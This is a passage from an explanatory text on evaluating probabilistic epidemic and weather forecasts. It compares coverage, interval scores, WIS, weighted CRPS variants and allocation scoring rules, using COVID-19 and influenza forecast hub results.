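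Such scores show which of two models is better, but a supervisor has to decide whether one bank's model is acceptable. Ziegel and colleagues call the first task comparative evaluation and the second absolute evaluation. Counting exceptions is absolute evaluation, which may help explain why the Basel 3 backtest still counts exceptions against value-at-risk, although capital now depends on expected shortfall.

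### What coverage can detect

Coverage is similarly useful to a public health agency because it has a fixed target. A WIS of 50 means little without another forecast to compare it with, but 95% intervals that contain only half of the outcomes are clearly overconfident. The CDC tracked coverage during the pandemic and stopped publishing COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021 because of repeated failures during surges. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

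*Forecasting* (2020) describes calibration as necessary for the best use of a forecast. A planner who uses the 95% quantile without adjusting it needs admissions to exceed it about 5% of the time. Low interval coverage can warn her that the rate is not 5%, but she must also check whether the misses fall above or below the interval.

Low coverage is a reliable warning of overconfidence only when the shortfall is large or the record is long. If misses are independent, accurate 90% intervals will contain at least 21 of 26 weekly outcomes in about 96% of winters. Coverage of 81% (21 of 26) over one winter therefore doesn't show that the forecasts are overconfident, but coverage of 50% does. Pooling many regions adds less information than the number of forecasts suggests, because epidemics often surge in many places at once.

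High coverage is weak evidence that a forecast is good. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, the ensemble tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred, but the observed peaks still fell inside its intervals. A planner who relied on its upper quantiles could have prepared far too much capacity.

### What interval scores repair

The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval, which fixes several of these faults. The forecaster who alternates between unlimited and impossible intervals gets an infinitely bad score. In the example with calm weeks and surges, the ideal forecaster has the better average interval score, 45.4 against 50.9, although her intervals are wider on average.

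The weighted interval score (WIS) can also rank two models in the opposite order to coverage. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead influenza forecasts from two models, SARIMA and KCDE, for the 2016/17 season. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, and KCDE's contained all of them, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80%. But KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because the two models' intervals were of similar width and KCDE's median and intervals were closer to the outcomes.

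Cramer and colleagues' results for COVID-19 deaths show how widely coverage and the WIS can differ. The table gives each team's WIS, adjusted for the difficulty of the team's forecasts, relative to a simple baseline that extended the latest weekly count.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 0.63 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 0.75 |
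| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 3.17 |

The last two models had nearly the same coverage, but one had more than three times the WIS of the other, so coverage would have been a poor way to choose between them. USC-SI_kJalpha had a better WIS than the baseline, partly because its medians were closer to the actual numbers of deaths. But its 95% intervals missed almost half of the outcomes, so anyone preparing for a bad case had reason to distrust its upper quantiles and needed to look at both measures.

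Better interval coverage need not mean a better weighted interval score (WIS). *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compared ways of combining American influenza models in 2023–24. Nearly all the national ensembles that weighted models by past performance had 95% coverage at least as close to the target as the unweighted ensemble's, but only three of them had a better WIS.

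The interval score still treats misses on both sides equally. Each admission outside a 90% interval adds 20 points, so misses add an average of 20 points a week to forecaster A's score and 200 to B's. If a forecaster's ten misses were each 100 admissions below the interval, they would also add an average of 200 points a week, although no patient would lack a bed. The interval score is 20 times the sum of the quantile scores at 5% and 95%, and only the 95% score measures the ministry's regret.

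The WIS has the same limitation. Its separate penalties for over- and underprediction show whether forecasts were too high or too low, but the total weights both equally. Bracher and colleagues note that other weights may suit other applications. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, propose adding to the interval score a threshold that reflects how people will use the forecast.

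The interval score and the WIS are also averaged over weeks, so ten equal misses have the same effect whether they are consecutive or spread over two years. If a hospital can recover from one bad week but not from four in a row, its loss depends on the order of the weeks, which an average of weekly scores doesn't capture.

The WIS does depend on the size of a miss, as in Bracher and colleagues' example in which 190 cases occurred. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) revised the scores in that example to 105.3 for forecast F and 88.9 for forecast G, without changing their ranking.

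### Cooke's criticism

Roger Cooke argues in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2022) that these scores reward narrow intervals too generously. His example is an outcome that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct central 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected interval score of 0.95. A forecaster who gives the single point 0.5 and claims that it has a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.83, which is better because it is lower, even though she is almost certain to be wrong.

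The example compares intervals with different stated levels, and the interval score is not meant for that. Cooke acknowledges that the example fails if a 90% interval is required, since the single point would then score 5. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub fixed the levels in advance for every team, so forecasters could not improve their scores by choosing a different level.

His argument about the CRPS is harder to dismiss. *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (2022) compares two forecasts of the same outcome, one spread evenly from 0 to 0.7 and the other from 0.3 to 0.7. The outcome falls outside the forecast range 30% of the time for the first and 60% for the second. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197, because the second forecast's sharpness makes up for missing the outcome twice as often.

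The correct forecast scores 0.167, so the CRPS still ranks the truth first. The two wrong forecasts tie, but they are not equally useful to every planner. A planner with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, like the ministry, does slightly better with the narrower forecast, because its 95% quantile is higher (0.68 against 0.665). A planner with a ratio of 0.95 does better with the wider one. The share of outcomes outside a forecast's range therefore does not determine which forecast is more useful.

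Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, make a similar objection to the Brier score. Two experts each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using each of the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% on 100 days. Expert 1 is perfectly calibrated. For expert 2, it rains on 1 of the 100 days at each probability below 50% and on 99 of the 100 days at each probability above 50%. On the 0-to-1 scale, expert 2 has a much better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, although her probabilities are badly wrong.

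But the cost-loss model supports the Brier score here. At any threshold, a user protects on the same number of days with either expert. With expert 2, she is unprotected on rainy days no more often than with expert 1, and usually less often. A user who acts on both experts' probabilities as stated therefore has no reason to prefer the calibrated one.

Nane and Cooke then change expert 2's rain counts from 1 and 99 to 17 and 83, which makes the Brier scores equal. Expert 2 is now better for users with ratios between 0.35 and 0.65, and expert 1 is better for those with ratios from 0.05 to 0.35 and from 0.65 to 0.95. Here the equal scores do hide a difference that matters, which a Murphy diagram would show.

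Evidence from Cooke's own field strongly supports his concern about overconfidence. Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies and found that outcomes fell far too often in the extreme percentiles of the experts' distributions. Cooke's method for combining experts' forecasts therefore measures calibration separately and gives it more influence than sharpness.

Bracher and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Nane and Cooke thank Bracher for discussions of their alternative to the CRPS. This alternative scores only the percentile at which each outcome falls, and they acknowledge that it is not proper. It also shares some of the weaknesses of coverage. A forecaster gets the best possible score if every outcome falls exactly at her median, however wide her distributions are. Outcomes that always fall at the 40th percentile also score the same as outcomes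 split equally between the 40th and the 60th.

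## Weighting a score towards the outcomes that matter

Rare disasters matter greatly to some users but have little effect on standard scores. Suppose a flood has a true probability of 1%, but a forecast gives it 0.1%. The forecast's expected Brier score is worse than that of the true probability by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, a difference of less than 1%. A farmer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.005 can protect her barn for 0.005 L, where L is her loss if the barn floods unprotected, so she should protect it whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.5%. If she trusts the forecast, she does nothing and loses 0.01 L on average, twice what protection would have cost.

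A forecaster who gives 51% to an event with a true probability of 50% receives a Brier penalty of 0.0001, which is larger than the penalty for the flood error. The flood error therefore hardly shows in an average over common and rare events. The log score penalizes the flood forecast by 0.014 and the other by only 0.0002, because it gives much more weight to users with very low ratios.

*The problem with the Brier score* considers an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 20%, although it is completely wrong whenever the event occurs. The paper appeals to intuition, but the cost-loss model shows which users each forecast harms. The 0% forecast leaves everyone with a cost-loss ratio below 0.1 unprotected, and a user with a ratio of 0.01 pays on average ten times as much as necessary. A forecast of 25% misleads only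 users with ratios between 0.1 and 0.25, who protect when they shouldn't.

The log score isn't always the better choice for rare events, however. If two forecasts miss the true probability by equal amounts, it gives a better score to the one that overstates the probability of a rare event. Machete thinks this is right for droughts in the UK, but not for extreme inflation, where an exaggerated probability could set off panic buying.

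### Judging forecasts only by disasters

If an evaluator who cares about disasters scores forecasts only on the occasions when one happened, a forecaster does well by always predicting a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015).

They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and compared an ideal forecaster, a climatological forecaster and an "extremist", who always added 2.5 to the centre of the ideal forecaster's bell curve. The table compares their average scores, including a weighted score that the next part of this section explains.

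| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. This happens when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the centre a much better predictor of the outcome, the ideal forecaster also scored best on the extremes.

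The public often judges forecasters in this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted. Lerch and colleagues also cite Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, in which forecasters who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

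Giving disasters extra weight, instead of ignoring everything else, has the same flaw. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score S by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. A forecaster who believes that outcomes have density g(y) then expects to score

∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy

Apart from a constant factor, this is what she would expect from the original score S if she believed in a density proportional to w(y)g(y). Since S is proper, she does best by reporting that density instead of g. In the ministry's example, she believes there is a 5% chance of more than 120 admissions. If months above 120 count ten times as much as others, she does best to report a chance of about a third. If only those months count, she does best to report 100%.

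Evaluators can still group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, as they do when they check calibration. This does not reward exaggeration, because each group includes the forecaster's false alarms.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put the weight inside the CRPS instead. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

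twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where w(x) is a nonnegative weight on threshold x. The evaluator chooses the weights in advance, and they don't depend on the outcome. At each threshold the formula uses the Brier score, which is proper, so the weighted sum is proper too. The idea is older than the name. The *Weighted scoring rules* page of the scoringrules software traces it to an early remark that an experimenter could raise the weight for values of particular interest.

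Suppose a ministry cares only about admissions above 106, the capacity of its wards, and sets the weight to 1 above that threshold and 0 below. The earlier ensemble had members at 90, 100 and 120. If 110 patients arrive, the thresholds from 106 to 110 contribute 4 × 4/9 = 1.78 and those from 110 to 120 contribute 10 × 1/9 = 1.11, for a total of 2.89. If 95 patients arrive, the ensemble still scores 14 × 1/9 = 1.56, because its member at 120 predicted an overflow that didn't happen. An ensemble with no member above 106 would have scored 0. False alarms count against a forecast even in months when admissions stay below capacity, which is why the extremist scores so badly in the last column of the table.

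A simpler way to calculate the same score is to raise every forecast value and outcome below 106 to 106, then apply the ordinary CRPS. The members become 106, 106 and 120, and for 110 admissions the score is again 2.89. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) points out that the shape of the forecast below the threshold then has no effect on the score. The score still depends on the total probability of staying below the threshold.

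The quantile-weighted version puts a weight v(τ) on each quantile level instead:

qwCRPS = 2 ∫ v(τ) × (quantile score at level τ) dτ

The ordinary CRPS adds up the regret of users at every threshold and cost-loss ratio, so weighting it by threshold or quantile can be read as choosing which users count. A threshold weight selects users by the size of event that harms them, and a quantile weight selects them by their cost-loss ratio, because a planner with ratio c needs the 1 − c quantile. If all the weight is on the 95% quantile, the score ranks forecasts by the regret of the ministry that has to decide how many beds to prepare.

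A threshold weight alone is less useful to the ministry with the spare ward. Putting all the weight on 106 admissions gives the Brier score for "more than 106", which still weights every ratio from 0 to 1 equally, but this ministry needs the regret at a ratio of 0.1. Weighting high flood levels would stop errors about ordinary river levels from hiding errors about floods, but it would still give the farmer's ratio of 0.005 no more weight than a ratio of 0.5.

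Lerch and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared four statistical models, two of which allowed both their equations and the size of economic shocks to change over time. A flexible autoregression, one of those two, had the best CRPS and log score for both variables. When they scored only the worst tenth or so of quarters, those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, the flexible autoregression scored worse than a simple one, and all four models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the flexible autoregression was again the best in most cases. For low growth one quarter ahead, it scored 0.052, against 0.062 for the simple one.

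Weather researchers have used threshold weights to find differences in forecast performance that standard scores can miss. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes a comparison in which meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error. In a rainfall example in *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), statistical correction improved on the raw ensemble by a larger proportion for heavy rain than for rain in general, although three correction methods scored almost the same.

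*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's single forecasts into calibrated distributions, then applies the threshold weight. The resulting score measures how much information the forecasts contain about extremes after their biases are removed, so someone who uses the raw forecasts may get less benefit than the score suggests.

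Another proper score, the outcome-weighted CRPS, compares only the parts of the forecast distributions above the threshold, rescaled so that each adds up to 100%. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) points out that it ignores the probability of crossing the threshold. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of a flood gets the same score as one who gives 50%, if they agree about how high a flood would be. Adding a Brier score for the crossing helps, but when no flood occurs, the combined score doesn't distinguish a forecaster who warned of a small flood from one who warned of a huge one, as the threshold-weighted CRPS does.

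The evaluator still has to choose the weights, and Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that users should choose them rather than forecasters. They also object that the threshold-weighted CRPS gives more importance to places where extremes vary more. A region with modest storms will have built smaller drains, so an accurate forecast may matter just as much there as in a region with severe storms. They therefore divide the score by its expected value under the forecast and add a logarithmic correction to keep it proper.

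### Scoring epidemics on a log scale

Epidemic forecasters have a similar problem with scale, because large countries and peak weeks dominate an average WIS. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) proposes taking the logarithm of both forecasts and outcomes before calculating the score. The score then measures relative error, so a forecast of 50 when 100 cases occur is as bad as one of 5,000 when 10,000 occur.

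Scoring forecasts on a log scale also measures errors in the growth rate. Suppose a region has 100 cases and the number doubles to 200 in two weeks. One forecaster predicts no growth, and another predicts growth at twice the true rate, which gives 400 cases. Their errors are 100 and 200 cases, so the forecaster who expected no growth gets a better ordinary score. On a log scale, both errors are ln 2, because the two forecasters are equally wrong about the growth rate.

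The method is a special case of the threshold-weighted CRPS. Substituting the logarithm into the CRPS formula gives

CRPS on the log scale = ∫ (1/x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

so the weight on threshold x is 1/x. The thresholds between 10 and 20 cases count as much in total as those between 1,000 and 2,000. A weight for extremes shifts attention to high numbers, while the log scale shifts it to low ones.

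Bosse and colleagues compared scores on the natural and log scales for seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 locations, submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022. The models usually ranked similarly on both scales for a single forecast, but their rankings by average score differed considerably. The Hub's ensemble was the best model on both scales. A model called ILM-EKF did better for cases on the log scale because its overestimates were penalised less. The baseline model did worse on the log scale because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases, which makes a forecast very wide in relative terms.

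The scales also emphasised different mistakes. In Germany, the ordinary WIS was high when forecasts missed the peak of May 2022 and predicted further rises. On the log scale, the WIS gave more weight to forecasts that missed the start of an upswing, as in July 2021, when case numbers were still low.

The log scale therefore suits decisions that depend on growth or relative change, such as when to warn the public or order supplies that take weeks to arrive. It can also help an agency compare forecasts for regions of different sizes. It suits bed planning less well. If each patient without a bed costs €20,000, a shortage of 500 beds costs 100 times as much as a shortage of five, whatever the percentage error. Bracher and colleagues made a similar argument for giving more weight to places with many cases. Bosse and colleagues recommend using both scales and suggest that users could combine them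 with explicit weights.

Zero has no logarithm, so the usual solution is to add a small number a to every value before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues added 1. With a = 0.001, the smallest locations received the most weight, and with a very large a the weights were almost the same as on the ordinary scale. The choice of a therefore also affects which users' priorities the score reflects.

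Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, rather than of the data before scoring, makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the forecast that scored best then understated the true spread by 10%.

### A limit on useful accuracy

Marshall and colleagues also wanted to compare forecasts for hospitals and states of very different sizes, but they adjusted the score to each user's capacity to respond. Their weighted contextual interval score (WCIS) requires a number δ, the error beyond which a forecast is no longer useful. For a single-number forecast x, the score is

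min(|x − y|/δ, 1)

The value for an interval with stated level 1 − α is its interval score multiplied by α/(2δ), again capped at 1. The WCIS averages these values for the median and all the intervals, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a useless one.

Suppose a hospital can add or remove 20 beds before the patients arrive, so δ is 20. With the forecaster's median of 100 and her 50% and 90% intervals, the WCIS is 0.30 if 110 patients arrive and 0.87 if 130 do. It reaches 1 at 160 patients and would still be 1 at 1,000.

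Marshall and colleagues applied the score to 42 hospitals in Maryland, setting δ from how quickly each had previously changed its number of COVID-19 beds. Forecasts made 14 days ahead generally scored better than those made two days ahead, because a hospital has more time to correct a mistake. The team also evaluated four-week-ahead forecasts for US states from May 2021 to May 2022. The forecasts' usefulness fell sharply during surges and declines, and it varied more over time than between states.

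The cap makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of 100 admissions, a 30% chance of 150 and a 30% chance of 200. With δ = 20, she expects to score 0.7 on that part of the WCIS if she reports her median of 150, but 0.6, a lower and therefore better score, if she reports 100. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the score only for looking back at past forecasts, not for competitions or for building ensembles.

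*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* raises the more basic objection that the score is only informally motivated by usefulness and not derived from a decision. The formula doesn't include an action, so δ can't limit the loss from one, and the score treats 20 empty beds and 20 patients without beds as equally bad. A ministry that knows how bad each outcome is could build a loss function from that and its limited capacity, then use the resulting proper score. Without that knowledge, health officials can still use the WCIS to see when past forecasts were too inaccurate for their hospitals to adjust.

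### Too few extreme events

Weighting a score can't make up for a lack of data. If the true probability of a flood is 1% each year, there is a 37% chance that 100 years will pass without one. In that case, a forecast of 0.1% gets better Brier and log scores than a forecast of 1%.

A threshold weight can make this worse. If no outcome in the record exceeds the threshold, any probability a forecaster gave to higher values worsens their score, so the forecaster who gave those values the least probability scores best. Lerch and colleagues showed this with samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extremes were more common than under a bell curve. They compared a bell curve with a better forecast, a mixture of the bell curve and the true distribution. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS stopped detecting that the mixture was better and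 increasingly favoured the bell curve.

They also found that weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at telling forecasts apart. One reason is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that if one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities that the two gave to all the data. This is almost the same as comparing their log scores, and weighting that ignores ordinary outcomes loses evidence. In the economic case study, too, differences between models were generally less statistically significant under the weighted CRPS than under the ordinary one.

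One way to focus a score on a region of interest is to ignore the forecast's shape outside the region but keep its total probability there. The more recent *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* extends this method to many other proper scores, and finds that keeping this probability makes tests that compare forecasts within the region more powerful. This helps only if the evaluator has some data in the region.

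Other statisticians have questioned whether average scores can assess extremes at all. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues discuss work by two groups who showed that two distributions can have almost the same expected score but very different probabilities of the most extreme events. For example, a forecast might mix the true distribution with a tiny share of one in which huge values are much more common. The expected score would hardly change, but the added distribution would determine how likely the forecast makes the largest values.

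Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that this is a limit of the data, not of scoring rules. With n observations, no method can detect the mixture if nε is small, and the same kind of mixture can change a distribution's variance as well as its extremes. They still recommend scoring rules for practical questions such as the size of next year's heaviest rainfall, for which past yearly maxima provide data.

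Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving extra weight to high thresholds without ignoring the rest. For example, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe a weight of 2 above the threshold and 1 below it, which is the same as adding the ordinary CRPS to the threshold-weighted one.

They can also check whether they will have enough data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends simulating a simple case with the expected amount of data before looking at any observations, to see how often the scores would be enough to prefer one forecast over another. One of its examples divides a forecast into between 2,000 and 20,000 cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. With 2,000 cells, an evaluator should expect only about two earthquakes.

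## A score for dividing scarce hospital resources

Users who face different losses will want different weights in a weighted score. An evaluator who knows exactly which decision a forecast will serve can instead calculate the loss from that decision. Aaron Gerding, Nicholas Reich, Benjamin Rogers and Evan Ray did this in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* for the decision of how to allocate scarce medical supplies. Reich and Ray had earlier helped recommend the weighted interval score (WIS) for epidemic forecasts.

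In their problem, a health agency must divide K units of a resource, such as ventilators or oxygen cylinders, among N places before it knows how many patients each will have. It wants to minimize the unmet need, which is the total number of patients who need a unit and don't get one. The ministry that prepared 120 beds could have bought more at €1,000 each, but this agency can't get more than K units.

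CDC's *Behind the Model* reports that short-term forecasts helped guide the allocation of medical resources during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) points out that for seasonal influenza, officials more often have to decide whether to prepare for a severe season than how to allocate resources.

### Where each unit should go

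Suppose the agency has 250 units for two regions. The forecast for each region is a bell curve with a mean of 100 patients, but the standard deviation is 5 in region A and 30 in region B. If the agency sends 125 units to each, the last unit in A will almost certainly go unused, while one more unit in B would have a 20% chance of being needed. The agency should move units from A to B until the last unit in A is as likely to be needed as one more unit in B, which happens at 107 units for A and 143 for B. Each region then has a 92% chance of having enough.

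The same reasoning works for any number of places. If place i receives x_i units, one more unit there would be useful only if need exceeds x_i, which has probability 1 − F_i(x_i) under the forecast. Whenever this probability differs between two places, moving a unit to the place with the higher one reduces the expected unmet need. At the best allocation, every place therefore has the same forecast probability τ of having enough:

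x_i = the τ quantile of the forecast for place i
x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N = K

Inventory managers have long known this solution and often credit it to a 1963 book by Hadley and Whitin. A computer finds τ by trial and error. It might start with the median for every place, add up the units, and try a higher level if the total is below K or a lower one if it is above.

The rule is closely related to the ministry's rule for buying beds, which was to stop at the 1 − C/L quantile, where C was the price of a bed and L the loss from a missing one. The agency pays no price, but a unit sent to one place is unavailable to the others. At the best allocation, one more unit would save L(1 − τ) on average, so the agency divides its supply as if each unit cost that much. With 250 units for the two regions, it acts like a planner with a cost-loss ratio of 0.08. With 150 units, it should send 93 to A and 57 to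 B, and it acts like a planner with a ratio of 0.92. The quantile that matters to the agency depends on how scarce the resource is, but the WIS always averages over the same quantiles.

The agency needs a separate distribution for each place but doesn't need to know whether surges in different places tend to coincide. It wants to minimize the sum of the expected shortages, which doesn't depend on whether the shortages coincide.

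### Avoidable unmet need

The loss from an allocation is the total unmet need, multiplied by L, the loss per patient. Some of this need may be unavoidable, because even someone who knew every place's need in advance would have only K units. Gerding and colleagues subtract this part to get the allocation score:

allocation score = L × [Σ max(0, y_i − x_i) − max(0, Σ y_i − K)]

where y_i is the actual need in place i. With L = 1, the score is the number of patients who went without a unit but could have had one under a perfect division. It is a kind of regret, and 0 is the best possible score. Because it comes from a loss function and the best action under the forecast, it is also proper.

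The paper's example has two places, and the forecast of need in each is an exponential distribution, in which higher values are steadily less likely. The mean is 1 for the first place and 4 for the second. The τ quantile of an exponential distribution is its mean multiplied by −ln(1 − τ), so the best allocation always gives the second place four times as many units as the first. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10. The table shows the scores for K = 5 and K = 10 from the paper, and for two larger supplies.

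| Units available (K) | Sent to the two places | Unmet need | Unavoidable unmet need | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2.2 and 8.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 3 and 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast underestimated the second place's need relative to the first's, but the error matters only for some supplies. With 5 units, both places can use everything they receive, so any division that sends the first place at most one unit does equally well. With 15 units, both have enough despite the error. The score is highest at 11 units, which is exactly the total need. A score of 0 may therefore mean only that the supply was too small or too large for the division to matter.

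If K is uncertain, the evaluator can average the allocation score over a range of supplies, with more weight on the likelier ones. This is the integrated allocation score:

integrated score = ∫ (allocation score at K) × p(K) dK

where p(K) is the weight on supply K. In the example, with equal weight on every supply from 0 to 15 units, it is 0.3. The CRPS similarly averages over planners with different cost-loss ratios, but here the evaluator can base the weights on what the agency knows about its stock.

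Doubling both means, to 2 and 8, does not change the allocation or its score, because the second place still gets four times as many units as the first. Standard scores do change. The CRPS, added over the two places, falls from 4.9 to 3.0 because the doubled forecast is much closer to the 10 patients in the second place. An agency that had to decide how many units to buy would have done better with the doubled forecast, but one that only divides a fixed supply has no reason to prefer either.

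Gerding and colleagues conclude that the score essentially measures whether a forecast gets the relative needs of different places right. This is exactly true when the forecast distributions differ only in scale, as they do here, but otherwise the overall level of the forecasts can matter too. For example, if a forecaster raised the mean for regions A and B from 100 to 125 patients without changing the standard deviations, the agency would divide its 250 units evenly instead of sending 107 and 143.

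An error in one place's forecast also affects the allocations to the others. If the forecaster raises the first place's mean from 1 to 2 and leaves the second's at 4, the agency sends 3.3 of its 10 units to the first place and 6.7 to the second. The allocation score rises from 1 to 2.3, and all the additional unmet need is in the second place, whose forecast hasn't changed. The CRPS rises by only 0.2 for the first place and stays the same for the second.

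### Subtracting or dividing by the best result

In *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models to select a top K subset*, Heuton, Muench and colleagues (2025) consider a related problem in which an agency has the resources to prevent overdoses at only K of many sites. They use a measure called the fraction of best possible reach, which is the number of overdoses at the chosen sites divided by the number at the K sites that turned out to have the most. A trial in Rhode Island has used it to assess overdose forecasts.

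Dividing by the best possible result can change which action is best, while subtracting it can't. Suppose an agency can help one of two sites. The first has one overdose every month. The second has 20 overdoses in one month out of ten and none in the others. Choosing the second site reaches an average of two overdoses a month, against one for the first. But the average fraction of best possible reach is 0.10 for the second site and 0.91 for the first, because a month with one overdose has the same weight as a month with 20. Heuton and colleagues find that ranking sites by their expected number of overdoses is not the best strategy under this measure. An agency that wants to reach as many people as possible should subtract the best possible result instead, as the allocation score does.

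### Forecasts of the first Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues tested the allocation score on forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts predicted the number of new hospital admissions 14 days ahead in each American state and Washington, DC. They covered 15 weeks, from late November 2021 to the end of February 2022, when the first Omicron wave rose and fell. The researchers imagined an agency with 15,000 units of a resource and assumed that each new admission needed one. This supply would have been too small at the peak and more than enough before and after it.

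They also scored two simple alternatives to a sophisticated forecast. One was the Hub's baseline model, which extends the latest count with a margin of uncertainty. The other divided the units in proportion to each state's population. The WIS can't assess the second method because it involves no forecast, but the allocation score can assess any division of the units. Officials can therefore use the allocation score to check whether a forecast improves on what they already do.

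Both alternatives resemble rules that the US government used. In February 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Lifesaving COVID medications can be hard to come by* (2022), it shared most COVID-19 treatments among the states by population, except for the antibody drug sotrovimab, which it shared according to cases and hospitalization rates. Government slides published by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, show that officials had earlier divided the antiviral drug remdesivir according to hospitalizations alone. They divided antibodies according to each state's hospitalizations plus a tenth of its confirmed cases, so a state with 1,000 hospitalizations and 10,000 cases had a total of 2,000.

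The table shows the results for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, and the averages over the 13 weeks for which all nine models in the table submitted forecasts. The WIS is the average over states.

| Method | Allocation score, 3 January | WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | WIS, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
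| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 1,089 | 169 | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 1,084 | 169 | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 164 | 929 | 110 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |

On 3 January, USC-SI_kJalpha had the best WIS, 91, but its allocation score was 995, against 669 for CU-select. Hospitals admitted 19,581 patients that day, so about 4,600 would have gone without a unit however well the agency had divided its 15,000 units. In a national shortage, the allocation score equals the number of units left idle in states that received too many. CU-select's forecast would have left 4.5% of the units idle, and USC-SI_kJalpha's 6.6%. Choosing USC-SI_kJalpha for its better WIS would have left 326 more patients without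 a unit than choosing CU-select.

Comparing CU-select with JHUAPL-Bucky shows how this can happen. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS that day because its forecasts were closer to the actual numbers in many states, and its wider intervals contained more of them. But its forecasts would have sent too many units to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which the WIS penalized heavily. They would have sent too many units to Ohio, but overall they better predicted how need would differ between states.

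Over the 13 weeks, the two rankings of the nine models were broadly similar. The same four models were the best under both scores, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the ten models with forecasts for 3 January, the correlation was only 0.33. USC-SI_kJalpha had the best WIS near the peak but was the worst of the nine over the 13 weeks under both scores.

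JHUAPL-SLPHospEns had the best average WIS among the models but the fourth-best allocation score. Its weekly rank was consistently near the top by WIS but varied widely by allocation score. CMU-TimeSeries, which missed too many weeks to be included in the 13-week comparison, was consistently good by allocation score but middling by WIS.

COVIDhub-ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had the best average allocation score and was the only model to beat division by population. *From metric to action* similarly found that ensembles of COVID-19 case forecasts often, but not always, had the most value for different decision-makers. COVIDhub-ensemble beat division by population by 75 patients a week, or 0.5% of the supply, and did slightly worse than it on 3 January. An official could reasonably consider this gain too small to justify replacing a simple rule that every state understands.

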